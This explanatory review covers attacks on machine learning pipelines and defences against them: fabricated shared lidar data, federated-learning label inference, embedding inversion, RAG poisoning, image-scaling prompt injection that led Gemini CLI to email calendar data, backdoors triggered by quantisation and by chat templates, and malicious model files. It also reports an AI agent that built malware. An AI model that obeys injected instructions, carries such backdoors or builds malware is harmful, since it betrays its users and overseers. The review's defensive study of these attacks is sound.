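As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each car mark the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown and send this map to the others. The check raises an alarm when the system detects an object on ground that an honest car marked as free, or detects nothing on ground marked as occupied. It can't work where no honest car sees the spot. They report that it catches 91.5% of attacks with under 3% false alarms, although their results for individual attacks range from 81% to 84%. The maps are about 10 kilobytes each, and the check takes 92 milliseconds, just within one lidar cycle.

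Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, got around this defence by slightly shifting the apparent position of a real car instead of inventing one. If the shift is at most half a metre, the false position lies mostly on ground that the honest cars also mark as occupied. Repeating the shifts over several frames makes the victim's software predict that the other car is about to change lanes. In a driving simulator, this caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs. The reverse attack, which made an obstacle appear to be outside the victim's lane, delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. Older defences caught about 4% to 13% of the attacks in recorded driving scenes.

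The attack depends on intermediate fusion having no limit on feature strength. At normal strength, the honest cars' features usually outweighed the attacker's. In one example, the detected position overlapped the attacker's chosen one by only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the attacker's features by 1.5 raised the overlap to 0.71, while much larger factors distorted the result.

The attack changes less than 0.04% of the feature map, too little for a global comparison to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore propose comparing the cars' features around each important object separately. Their check takes under 5 milliseconds and caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated scenes and 49% to 53% in real recordings, with a 5% false alarm rate.

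However, the check mainly detects the amplification. In single-frame tests on simulated data, a version of the attack without amplification succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, and the check caught only 9% to 15% of them. A cap on the strength of each car's features would probably also stop the most effective attacks but leave a weaker one that is harder to detect.

Another approach is for a car to trust only other cars that agree with it. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a method in which the car combines features from random groups of cars, compares each result with what it sees by itself, and keeps a group that matches. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers the harder case in which the car's own features may also be false, so it has no trusted view to compare with.

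Agreement is also a poor test when cars share data because they see different things. If only one car in five can see a child behind a parked van, a rule that requires agreement would discard its report, just as Krum discarded the honest update from the children's hospital. With an "unknown" category in the map, the other four views don't count as evidence that no child is there, but they can't confirm that she is.

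### Organisations that hold different columns

In *vertical federated learning*, organisations hold different columns of data about the same people. For example, a hospital may have X-rays and know who had pneumonia, while a pharmacy chain knows what the same patients were prescribed. They can train a joint model without exchanging their records:

1. They work out which patients they have in common.
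2. Each runs its own columns through its own model, and the pharmacy sends the resulting embedding to the hospital.
3. The hospital feeds both embeddings into a final model and compares the prediction with the true label.
4. The hospital returns a gradient that tells the pharmacy how to adjust its model.

*Split learning* divides a single network between parties in the same way. One party computes the first layers and sends the intermediate features to another, which computes the rest.

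The pharmacy isn't supposed to learn the diagnoses, but the returned gradient can reveal them, which is called *label inference*. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and the final model adds the two and uses logistic regression to turn the sum into a probability p. The gradient for the pharmacy's number is again the prediction minus the label. If p is 0.3, the pharmacy receives −0.7 for a patient with pneumonia and 0.3 for one without. Because p is always between 0 and 1, the gradient's sign is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

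Adding up the gradients of several patients may not hide their labels. Suppose the pharmacy holds the values (1, 0) for one patient and (1, 1) for another, and receives a summed gradient of (−0.3, 0.3) for its two weights. Only the second patient affects the second entry, so that patient's p − y is 0.3. The first patient's must then be −0.6, which means that patient's label is pneumonia. *VTarbel* (2025) cites an attack that solved such equations and inferred the labels with 100% accuracy. In this simple form, the attack needs at least as many independent measurements as there are patients in the sum.

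The hospital can add noise to the gradients. Noise with a typical size of 1 would hide the sign of −0.7 fairly well in a single message, but the pharmacy gets a new message about the same patient in every pass over the data. Averaging 25 of them shrinks independent noise to about 0.2. Stronger noise makes the joint model worse. Noise also does little against a second attack that *VTarbel* describes, in which the pharmacy adds an output layer to its own trained model. It could train that layer on a few patients whose diagnoses it already knows. Better joint training makes the pharmacy's model more useful for this attack.

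In *feature reconstruction*, the hospital tries to recover the pharmacy's data from the embeddings. If the pharmacy turns two private values, 3 and 40, into their sum and difference, it sends 43 and −37. A hospital that knows the formula can add these and halve the result to get 3. If the pharmacy sends only the 43, many pairs of values fit. When the encoding is more complicated, the hospital can train a network to generate pharmacy records that lead the joint model to the same predictions as the real records, though different records may produce the same prediction. Sending fewer numbers or adding noise makes reconstruction harder, but both also remove information that the joint model could have used.

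The pharmacy can plant a backdoor without changing any labels. It first infers which patients are healthy, then adds an unusual signal, or trigger, to their embeddings during training so that the final model learns to associate the trigger with health. If the trigger lowers the model's internal score by 4, a patient with a score of 2 (an 88% probability of pneumonia) drops to −2 (12%). *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) proposes a backdoor for vertical federated learning that needs no trigger. The lidar experiments suggest that clean data from a second source won't necessarily prevent a backdoor, although the attackers in those experiments could also change the labels.

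The hospital can cap the size of the pharmacy's embeddings, or leave them out at random during training so that the final model relies on them less. Either measure also reduces the influence of genuine prescriptions. Consistency checks are weaker here than between cars because the two organisations don't observe the same thing. Antibiotics for a patient with a clear X-ray may mean that the record is false or that the patient has an infection elsewhere in the body, and the hospital wanted the pharmacy's data partly to learn about such cases.

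### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Many organisations now store embeddings of their documents in a searchable database. When someone asks a question, the system embeds it, finds the passages with the highest cosine similarity and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Some people treat the embeddings as harmless because they look like random numbers.

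*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can reconstruct short texts from their embeddings. The attack guesses a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the stolen embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as patients' full names from embedded clinical notes. The attacker must be able to run the same embedding model, because each guess has to be embedded before it can be compared.

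*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weakened that requirement. Different models give the same text different numbers but tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. In a simplified example, one model might place "fever", "cough" and "fracture" at angles of 0, 20 and 90 degrees, and another at 130, 150 and 220. The gaps are the same, so turning the first pattern by 130 degrees gives the second. Jha and colleagues trained a network to find a much more complicated translation between models without any matching pairs of embeddings. An attacker who has stolen only the embeddings can then translate them into the space of a familiar model. The translations were good enough to infer topics and sensitive attributes, which reveal less than the exact wording would but could still expose a patient's illness.

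Adding noise to the stored embeddings makes both attacks harder, but it can change the search results. If the best passage has a similarity of 0.82 to the question and the next has 0.80, an error of 0.03 can reverse their order. An attacker who knows about the noise can also train on noisy examples. An organisation that stores sensitive notes should therefore protect the embeddings as carefully as the notes.

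### A few false documents in a shared store

Anyone who can add documents to the store may be able to control some of the answers. A false document has to be similar enough to the expected question for the system to retrieve it, and it has to lead the language model to give the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) achieved an attack success rate of 90% by adding five false texts per target question to a store of millions. A large store offers little protection because the language model receives only the few highest-ranked passages. If these are all false, the other documents have no effect on the answer.

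As with the false web pages that chatbots repeated, deleting the false documents ends the attack, but they are hard to find if they resemble ordinary text. The system could retrieve 20 passages instead of five, so that five false ones would make up only a quarter of the total. But this takes more computing, brings in passages that are less relevant, and works only until the attacker adds more documents. Allowing one passage per author forces the attacker to use several accounts, but it may also leave out useful passages by the best-informed author.

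The system could also accept only an answer that most of the passages support. But suppose a hospital's store holds 15 older documents that give a drug's previous dose and one new guideline that halves it. A majority rule would discard the new guideline and recommend twice the correct dose, even though nobody has attacked the store.

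## What can change or leak when data and models are moved to another system?

*Migration* means moving data or a model to another store, format, software version or machine. For example, a hospital that replaces its database has to copy the old records into the new one, and an engineer usually has to convert a large model before running it on a small computer. Migration can damage data even without an attacker, because two programs may read the same bytes differently.

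### Errors nobody intended

A *character encoding* assigns a number to each character so that computers can store text. If the old and new databases use different encodings, a dose of "5 µg" can turn into "5 Âµg". A program that drops characters it doesn't recognise may leave "5 g", which is a million times as much.

Number formats cause similar trouble. A common 32-bit format for decimals cannot hold every whole number above 16,777,216, so patient ID 16,777,217 becomes 16,777,216 and two people's records merge. Column order also matters if the model receives measurements as an unlabelled list. Someone would soon notice if sodium (about 140) and potassium (about 4) were swapped, but a swap between two liver enzymes with similar normal values could go unnoticed for months.

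Images can change when they move to another system because programs shrink them in different ways. If four neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0, 200 and 0, a program that averages them gets 50, while one that keeps a single pixel gets either 0 or 200. A small bright spot on an X-ray might fade in one version and vanish in another. The security company Trail of Bits notes in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that popular software libraries implement even the same resizing method differently, and that bugs in them have long reduced models' performance.

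Missing values can distort a whole column. Older databases often mark a missing measurement with an impossible number, such as 999. Suppose 400 of one hospital's 20,000 records (2%) have no potassium reading, and the rest average 4.2 mmol/L. If the new database treats 999 as a real measurement, the average becomes

0.98 × 4.2 + 0.02 × 999 ≈ 24.1

Many models then rescale each measurement by subtracting the average and dividing by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, a dangerously high reading of 6.5 is 4.6 units above a normal 4.2 after rescaling. The false 999s raise the standard deviation to about 139, which shrinks that gap to less than 0.02. The model now receives nearly the same value for both patients, although the move changed neither reading. A missing-value code of 0 would be harder to spot, because it would lower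 the average only from 4.2 to 4.1.

### How to check a conversion

To check that a file was converted correctly, engineers have to compare its contents before and after. Comparing file hashes doesn't help, because even a correct conversion changes the file and therefore its hash.

They can start by counting the records, preferably hospital by hospital, because a lost record in one place and a duplicate in another would leave the total unchanged. They can then write every record from both databases with the same column order, encoding, date format and number of decimals, and hash the result. A glucose value of "7.0" on "04/03/2025" and one of "7.00" on "2025-03-04" then produce the same hash, while an altered value produces a different one.

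If the migration also changes units, the check has to convert them back. The check should be written by someone other than the person who wrote the migration script, since a person who confuses two units could make the same mistake in both programs. Resized images and rounded numbers won't match the originals exactly, so the engineers have to allow small differences, and an attacker could hide small changes among them.

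Summary statistics, such as each column's average, range and share of missing values, would expose the 999s at once. They are much less likely to reveal a careful attacker's changes. For example, raising 250 out of a million potassium readings by 2 moves the average by only 0.0005.

Finally, the hospital can run the old and new systems side by side on the same patients' records for a few weeks and investigate every case where their predictions differ. This tests the whole chain, including column order and image resizing. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears in those weeks, and it requires keeping two copies of everyone's records for longer.

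### Pictures that change when they shrink

An attacker can exploit the difference between a full-size image and its smaller version. If a program shrinks an image by keeping one pixel from each four-by-four block, an attacker who changes only those pixels alters 6.25% of the large image but all of the small one. Smoother methods blend all 16 pixels, but some pixels count more than others, so the attacker can concentrate on those.

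In August 2025, Trail of Bits hid written instructions in images so that the text became legible only when the images were shrunk. A user gave one of these images to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant had access to the calendar through Zapier, a service that links apps, and the connection's default settings approved every action without the user's confirmation. The trick also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and several other products, though the researchers first had to work out how each one resized images.

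Earlier attacks used the same method to poison training data. A doctor might approve a full-size X-ray of healthy lungs, while the model trains on a smaller version that shows something else. The file's hash would still match, because nobody changed the file after the doctor saw it.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version that the model receives. As a stronger and more general safeguard, it recommends that text in an image never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. A 2025 Black Hat Europe talk with the same title extended the warning to audio conversion and other steps that prepare data for a model.

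In a phone app, an attacker can tamper with these steps directly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and other small devices, describes a 2023 study of 320 apps built with Google's ML Kit. The researchers inserted code that changed images before they reached the model. This worked in 81.56% of the apps and required no knowledge of the models. In a 2021 study, another team added hidden behaviour to the models themselves in 54 of 116 Android apps. A real attacker would also have to get people to install the altered app, perhaps through an unofficial app store.

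### A conversion service that attackers could take over

Some older model files can run hidden code when a program opens them. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which stores only the weights, and offered a free service to convert old files. Anyone could enter the name of a public model, and the service's bot would open the old file, write a new one and propose it to the model's owner.

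In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that a malicious model could run an attacker's code inside Hugging Face's conversion service. The service was meant to make model files safe by converting them to the Safetensors format, but it had to open the original file first, which ran the code. The converter checked that the old and new files differed in size by no more than 1%, but the attacker's code ran before this check and could turn it off.

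The bot's access token was in the same environment. An attacker who stole it could have posed as an official Hugging Face bot and proposed altered models to any owner on the site. HiddenLayer also found that malicious changes persisted after a page refresh in a separate test space that imitated the service, so an attacker could probably have tampered with models that other users converted later.

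The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer did not steal the token and presented no evidence that anyone else had. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) had already listed the format's conversion program as vulnerable to this kind of code execution.

A service like this should convert each model in a fresh, isolated environment that contains no passwords. Owners can also check the result by comparing the weights in the two files one by one, because a change of format alone should leave every weight unchanged.

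### Models that misbehave only after compression

That comparison fails when the conversion is meant to change the weights. *Quantisation* compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Developers often test the full-precision model and assume the compressed one behaves nearly the same.

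Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed how to break that assumption in language models. Suppose compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and a model does something harmful if ten of its weights add up to more than 2.8. The attack has three steps:

1. Train a harmful model. Its ten weights are all 0.30, so they add up to 3.0.
2. Work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Here, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 still rounds to 0.3.
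3. Train the harmful behaviour away, but push any weight that leaves its range back inside. If each weight ends up at 0.26, the sum is 2.6 and the model is harmless.

The attacker publishes the harmless version. When a user compresses it, each 0.26 becomes 0.3, the sum returns to 3.0 and the harmful behaviour comes back. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or the compression software.

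One of their attacks made a programming model write insecure code once it was compressed. At full precision, 82.6% of the attacked model's answers were free of the security flaws they tested for, compared with 70.5% of the original's, so a cautious user might have preferred the attacked model. After compression to 8 bits, only 2.8% of its answers were free of those flaws. The test covered just four kinds of flaw in one programming language. Other attacks made models refuse harmless requests or advertise McDonald's.

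These experiments used simple rounding. Many people download models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Its most popular compression methods set the rounding scale separately for each small block of weights. With these methods, an attacker cannot calculate the exact safe range for each weight in advance. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Mind the Gap* by letting most weights move only between their original and compressed values. The compressed model usually stayed similar enough for the attack to work, and the attack could target nine GGUF variants at once with a single model.

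*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to military translation from English into Ukrainian. Its compressed models swapped words for friend and enemy. The study used artificial messages built from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than real messages would have.

| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Full precision | Compressed |
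|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder, 3 billion parameters | Code without the tested flaws | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma, 2 billion | Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.13% | 65.9% to 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Code without the tested flaws | 100% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Success of attempts to get harmful answers | 8.0% | 93.7% |
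| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100, 1.2 billion | Friend and enemy swapped | 0% | 83.3% to 85.0% |

Image classifiers are vulnerable too. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an older attack in which a backdoor works only if the model has been compressed and the picture contains a trigger. After compression to 8 bits, the attack success rate was above 90%.

Attackers may not need to supply the main model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through an adapter that the user downloads to fit a model to a task. Compression changes the trusted model's weights, for example from 0.26 to 0.3. The attacker cannot control these shifts, but can run the common compression methods beforehand and train the adapter to respond to the shifts they cause. Li and colleagues built adapters for content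 moderation, financial news and choosing software functions. The adapters passed tests at full precision and then changed the targeted decisions after compression, even with compression settings that the researchers hadn't used in training. A moderation adapter might, for example, label requests about illegal drugs as safe.

### Defences against compression attacks

Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can disrupt the attack, because it moves some weights into a different rounding range. In the 2024 study, noise with a typical size of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from one compressed model from 18.5% to 97.5% without hurting its other abilities, but ten times as much noise ruined its ability to program. The right amount varies between models. For Llama 3.1, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 already did some damage. A user who doesn't know which harmful behaviour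 to look for cannot easily tell whether the noise has removed it.

Choosing a compression method the attacker did not expect sometimes weakens the attack. When Dardini and colleagues prepared M2M100 for 8-bit compression and then used a 4-bit method, the share of swapped words fell from 86.4% to 5.5%. For another translation model, it fell only from 84.0% to 46.3%. An attacker can also prepare for many likely methods, as in the attack on nine GGUF variants.

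*ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the compressed model by using the full-precision model as a reference. The defender runs both on harmless inputs and corrects internal differences that compression introduced, without having to know what the attack does.

The simplest precaution is to test the model in the form people will use. Li and colleagues recommend running the same test before and after compression, comparing both sets of answers with the correct ones, and repeating this whenever the compression settings change. This would have caught most of the behaviours in the table if the test had checked for them.

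Users also often leave the compression to a stranger, who could tamper with the model. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file. In principle, anyone could repeat the compression and compare hashes, but this works only if the same inputs always give the same bytes.

Compressing the same model with different builds of the same program often gives different results, because computers round numbers and the builds may round at different points. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 gives 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A build that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face and found none that recorded the build settings needed to repeat the compression reliably.

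The problem looks fixable. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on ordinary PC processors. They also found one setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A matching hash would then prove that the stranger compressed the model honestly, but the model could still be unsafe, because honest compression activates the attacks above.

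### Old names and predictable addresses

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name and the model's name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and then upload a different model under the same account and model names.

The takeover can be hard to notice. Suppose a company moves its X-ray model to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so hospitals' software keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same software downloads the attacker's model.

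Unit 42 found models with abandoned account names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models in the cloud. The researchers registered one such name for each service, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and gained access to the computing environments that ran it. They did this as a demonstration and removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for models with abandoned account names and blocks their deployment.

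Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model, which Hugging Face identifies by a long code, instead of whatever currently has the model's name. They can also check the model and keep their own copy.

Predictable storage addresses create a similar risk. When a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI without choosing a storage area, Google's software built a name for one from the customer's project name and region. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes how an attacker could create a storage area with that name first and receive the customer's model, because the software checked whether the area existed but not who owned it.

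The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model before Google's service collected it. In the researchers' test, an automated program made the swap in 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the replacement model, its hidden code ran and stole a credential. The credential let the researchers read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of the customer's data tables. Google fixed the flaw in March and April 2026 by adding a random part to the name and checking who owns the storage area.

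Checking the collected file against a hash sent separately would have exposed the swap, because uploading a file, unlike converting it, should not change any bytes.

### Links, leftover copies and suppliers

People migrating data can leave it open to attackers, who then don't need to intercept the transfer. Cloud storage services can create a link that contains its own access key, so anyone with the link can open the data without logging in. A hospital engineer who wants to share one file of X-rays might create a link to the whole storage area, allow changes as well as reading, and set no expiry date. If the link later appears in a public code file, strangers can copy or poison all the hospital records stored there. A safer link covers one file, allows only reading, and expires when the transfer is over.

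Migration also creates extra copies of the data. The old database, an exported file, a temporary upload and the backups may all contain the same patient records, so deleting one copy leaves the others. The hospital should list every copy before the move and name someone to delete each one by a set date. It may want to keep the old system for a while in case the new one fails, but it must then protect both systems.

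The receiving machine can itself be a risk. *Defending Against Network Attacks for Secure AI Agent Migration in Vehicular Metaverses* (Wen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies AI assistants that move between roadside computers as a car drives. A hostile roadside computer could read or change the data that arrives with the assistant. The paper proposes scoring each computer's past behaviour and excluding suspicious ones, but tests this only in simulation.

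Companies that label or prepare training data hold copies too, often for many customers, so a single break-in can expose several organisations' records. A hospital can remove names, send only the images that need labels and require the company to delete them afterwards. These steps don't guarantee anonymity, since a rare condition and a date may be enough to identify someone.

After any such leak, the hospital needs to find out whether anyone took the data. An open link shows only that strangers could have read the records. Download logs can show that somebody did, and stolen records offered for sale would be stronger evidence of misuse. But if the hospital never switched on detailed logging, it can't conclude from a lack of suspicious entries that nobody took the data.

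## Can the file that carries a dataset or model be the attack?

HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could run an attacker's code inside Hugging Face's conversion service as soon as the service opened the file. A hospital that downloads a model takes a similar risk on its own computers. The download can do harm in three ways, and a defence against one often doesn't protect against the others. The file may run an attacker's code while it loads. It may use a safe format but contain poisoned weights that make the model misbehave. Or the weights may be clean, but someone may have altered the instructions stored with them, which the software passes to the model along with the user's question.

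### How opening a file can run code

A model in a computer's memory consists of many linked objects, such as tables of weights, the layers that contain them and settings. *Serialisation* turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that a program can save or send, and *deserialisation* rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Most machine learning code is written in Python, whose built-in format for this is *pickle*.

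A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and Python carries them out one by one. To restore the date of an X-ray, for example, the instructions might be:

1. Find the function that creates dates.
2. Take the numbers 2025, 3 and 4.
3. Call the function with these numbers and keep the result.

The first instruction can name almost any function on the computer. An attacker can name one that runs system commands and supply a command instead of the numbers. Python then runs the command during loading, before anyone has tested the model. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing. The same attack can happen when a program unpickles data it receives over a network.

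Safetensors, the safer format from Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function. The start of the file lists each table of weights with its name, number format, dimensions and position, and the rest of the file is numbers. To load a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at 16 bits each, the program copies 2 million bytes from the listed position and arranges them in rows.

### How common are pickle files and malicious models?

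In March 2025, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold a model and its companion files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most also offered the same model in Safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle version. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

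Pickle is still used because it can store almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, adopted it in 2018. Developers also keep old pickle files for compatibility. Even when a company releases a model in Safetensors, people who adapt it often add a pickle file containing their training settings.

Several teams have searched Hugging Face for malicious models. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, list two earlier searches that used the detectors MalHug and ModelTracer. The Next Web (2026) reported figures from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The most recent search, described in Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), looked at GGUF files.

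| Search | Size of search | Found |
|---|---|---|
| MalHug | About 760,000 models | 91 malicious models (0.012%) |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 models | 14 malicious models (0.11%) |
| Protect AI | More than 4 million models | 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues (about 1.3%) |
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads |

The shares differ a hundredfold, probably in large part because Protect AI counted files that merely look suspicious. Malicious files seem to be rare, although each search may have missed some. One is enough to compromise a hospital's computers, and those found so far have stolen passwords or given the attacker remote control of the machine.

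### Scanners and the files they misread

Most scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them, and check the functions it names against a blocklist. The list is never complete, because many harmless-looking functions can run code indirectly. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 such functions in common Python libraries, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. A scanner can instead flag every function that isn't on an approved list, but then it also flags many harmless models.

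A scanner also has to read each file exactly as PyTorch will. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in picklescan, a free scanner that Hugging Face relies on. In two of them, picklescan failed to read a file that PyTorch opened normally. In the third, it rated a dangerous function as merely suspicious. Picklescan's maintainer fixed all three in September 2025, three months before JFrog published them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1889* (2025) describes an earlier flaw of the same type, in which picklescan missed a second pickle file inside a model's archive. Attackers may have benefited from such gaps, since ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face with broken pickle files that picklescan could not scan properly.

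JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule would have caught malicious files that exploited either of the two reading failures. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, argues that a well-maintained blocklist is the best compromise. But its scanner on Hugging Face missed all three types of attack that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded as a test.

### Loaders that refuse unexpected functions

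A *restricted loader* carries out the instructions in a pickle file but refuses to call any function outside an approved list. PyTorch has had one on by default since version 2.6. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious model could still run code in the restricted mode, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database. PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe, according to the finder's report, which Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

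PyTorch's approved list is short, so the loader also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader would block. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their models will load, which leaves their users relying on scanners.

Kellas and colleagues' own loader, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each type of model:

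1. The user says which type of model the file should contain, and PickleBall reads the source code of the library that made it.
2. It works out which functions Python needs to rebuild that type of model and all its parts.
3. While the file loads, it blocks calls to any other function.

PickleBall took 14 seconds to make a list for a typical library and slowed loading by about 2%. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

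They tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 into which they had inserted new attacks. "False alarms" in the table are harmless models that a tool flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Type | Missed, Kellas and colleagues | False alarms, Kellas and colleagues | Missed, Pradhan and colleagues | False alarms, Pradhan and colleagues |
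|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | Reads the file | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Reads the file | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches it | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

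The two tests gave different results because they used different models. ModelTracer looks for signs such as network connections and ignores attacks that only read or write files, so its score depends on what the malicious models do. Scanners had already found nearly all the malicious models used in the smaller test, so it probably overstates how well scanners detect malicious models. Pradhan and colleagues took all the harmless models in the larger test from those that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed, so the 0% false alarm rate for picklescan and ModelScan is unsurprising.

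The 32% of models that PyTorch's restricted mode missed all relied on an attack that requires the user to first install a tampered software library. This result is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who can get a hospital to install such a library has little need for a malicious model.

The restricted loaders are therefore the most secure, but they are very inconvenient because many models won't load. PyTorch's restricted mode loaded none of 51 models made with YOLOv11, a popular library for recognising objects in images, and PickleBall loaded only 15. An attacker might also be able to do damage using only the approved functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

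Even a fairly low false alarm rate matters, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a hub has 760,000 pickle models, of which 91 are malicious, and ModelScan performs as it did in the smaller test. It would correctly flag about 81 models and wrongly flag about 48,000, so only one alarm in 600 would be real. Users who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore the scanner's warnings.

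### Datasets and settings that run code

A file can run code even if it doesn't use pickle. *Parquet*, a common format for large datasets, stores a table column by column and isn't supposed to run anything. But *CVE-2025-30065* (Wu, 2025) describes a flaw in Apache's Java library for Parquet. An attacker could make the code that read a file's description of its columns run the attacker's program. The flaw affected versions up to 1.15.0, and version 1.15.1 fixed it.

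The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw was rated 10.0, the highest possible severity score, and that to exploit it, an attacker would have to get a vulnerable system to read a specially made file. That could be easy in a network that automatically imports files from 50 hospitals. Unlike pickle, Parquet is not designed to run code, so updating one library was enough to fix the flaw.

Some datasets come with a *loading script*, a small program that downloads the records and arranges them for training. Anyone who runs the script runs its author's code, even if the records are plain text. To limit the risk, a hospital can accept only the data files, or run the script once on an isolated machine and keep the output.

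A model's settings file can also cause code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model that JFrog discovered on 24 November. Its settings file listed Python files, included with the model, for the loading library to run. These files searched the computer for passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face account. The library runs such files only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option.

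The first version also included malicious pickle files. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day. The only known victim was the attacker, because the AI agent that built the model uploaded its own keys when it tested the model on its own machine.

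### Clean weights with altered instructions

A language model takes one continuous text as input. Before every answer, a short program called a *chat template* combines the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any standing instructions into that text, with markers showing who wrote what. GGUF stores the template in the same file as the weights, while other formats usually keep it in a separate file beside them.

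Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, put a backdoor in 18 models by adding a few lines to their chat templates, without poisoning the training data or changing the weights. If the user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Otherwise, it produced the same text as before.

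The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and 15% with the altered template and the phrase together. Either one alone made almost no difference. Many of the wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

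An altered template can do more damage when the model is an agent. In one demonstration, a shopping agent at the payment page sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It did this in all four runs in which the trigger appeared. In a larger test, altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. A third model did so in 19%, often because it kept to the user's request or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it detected the attack.

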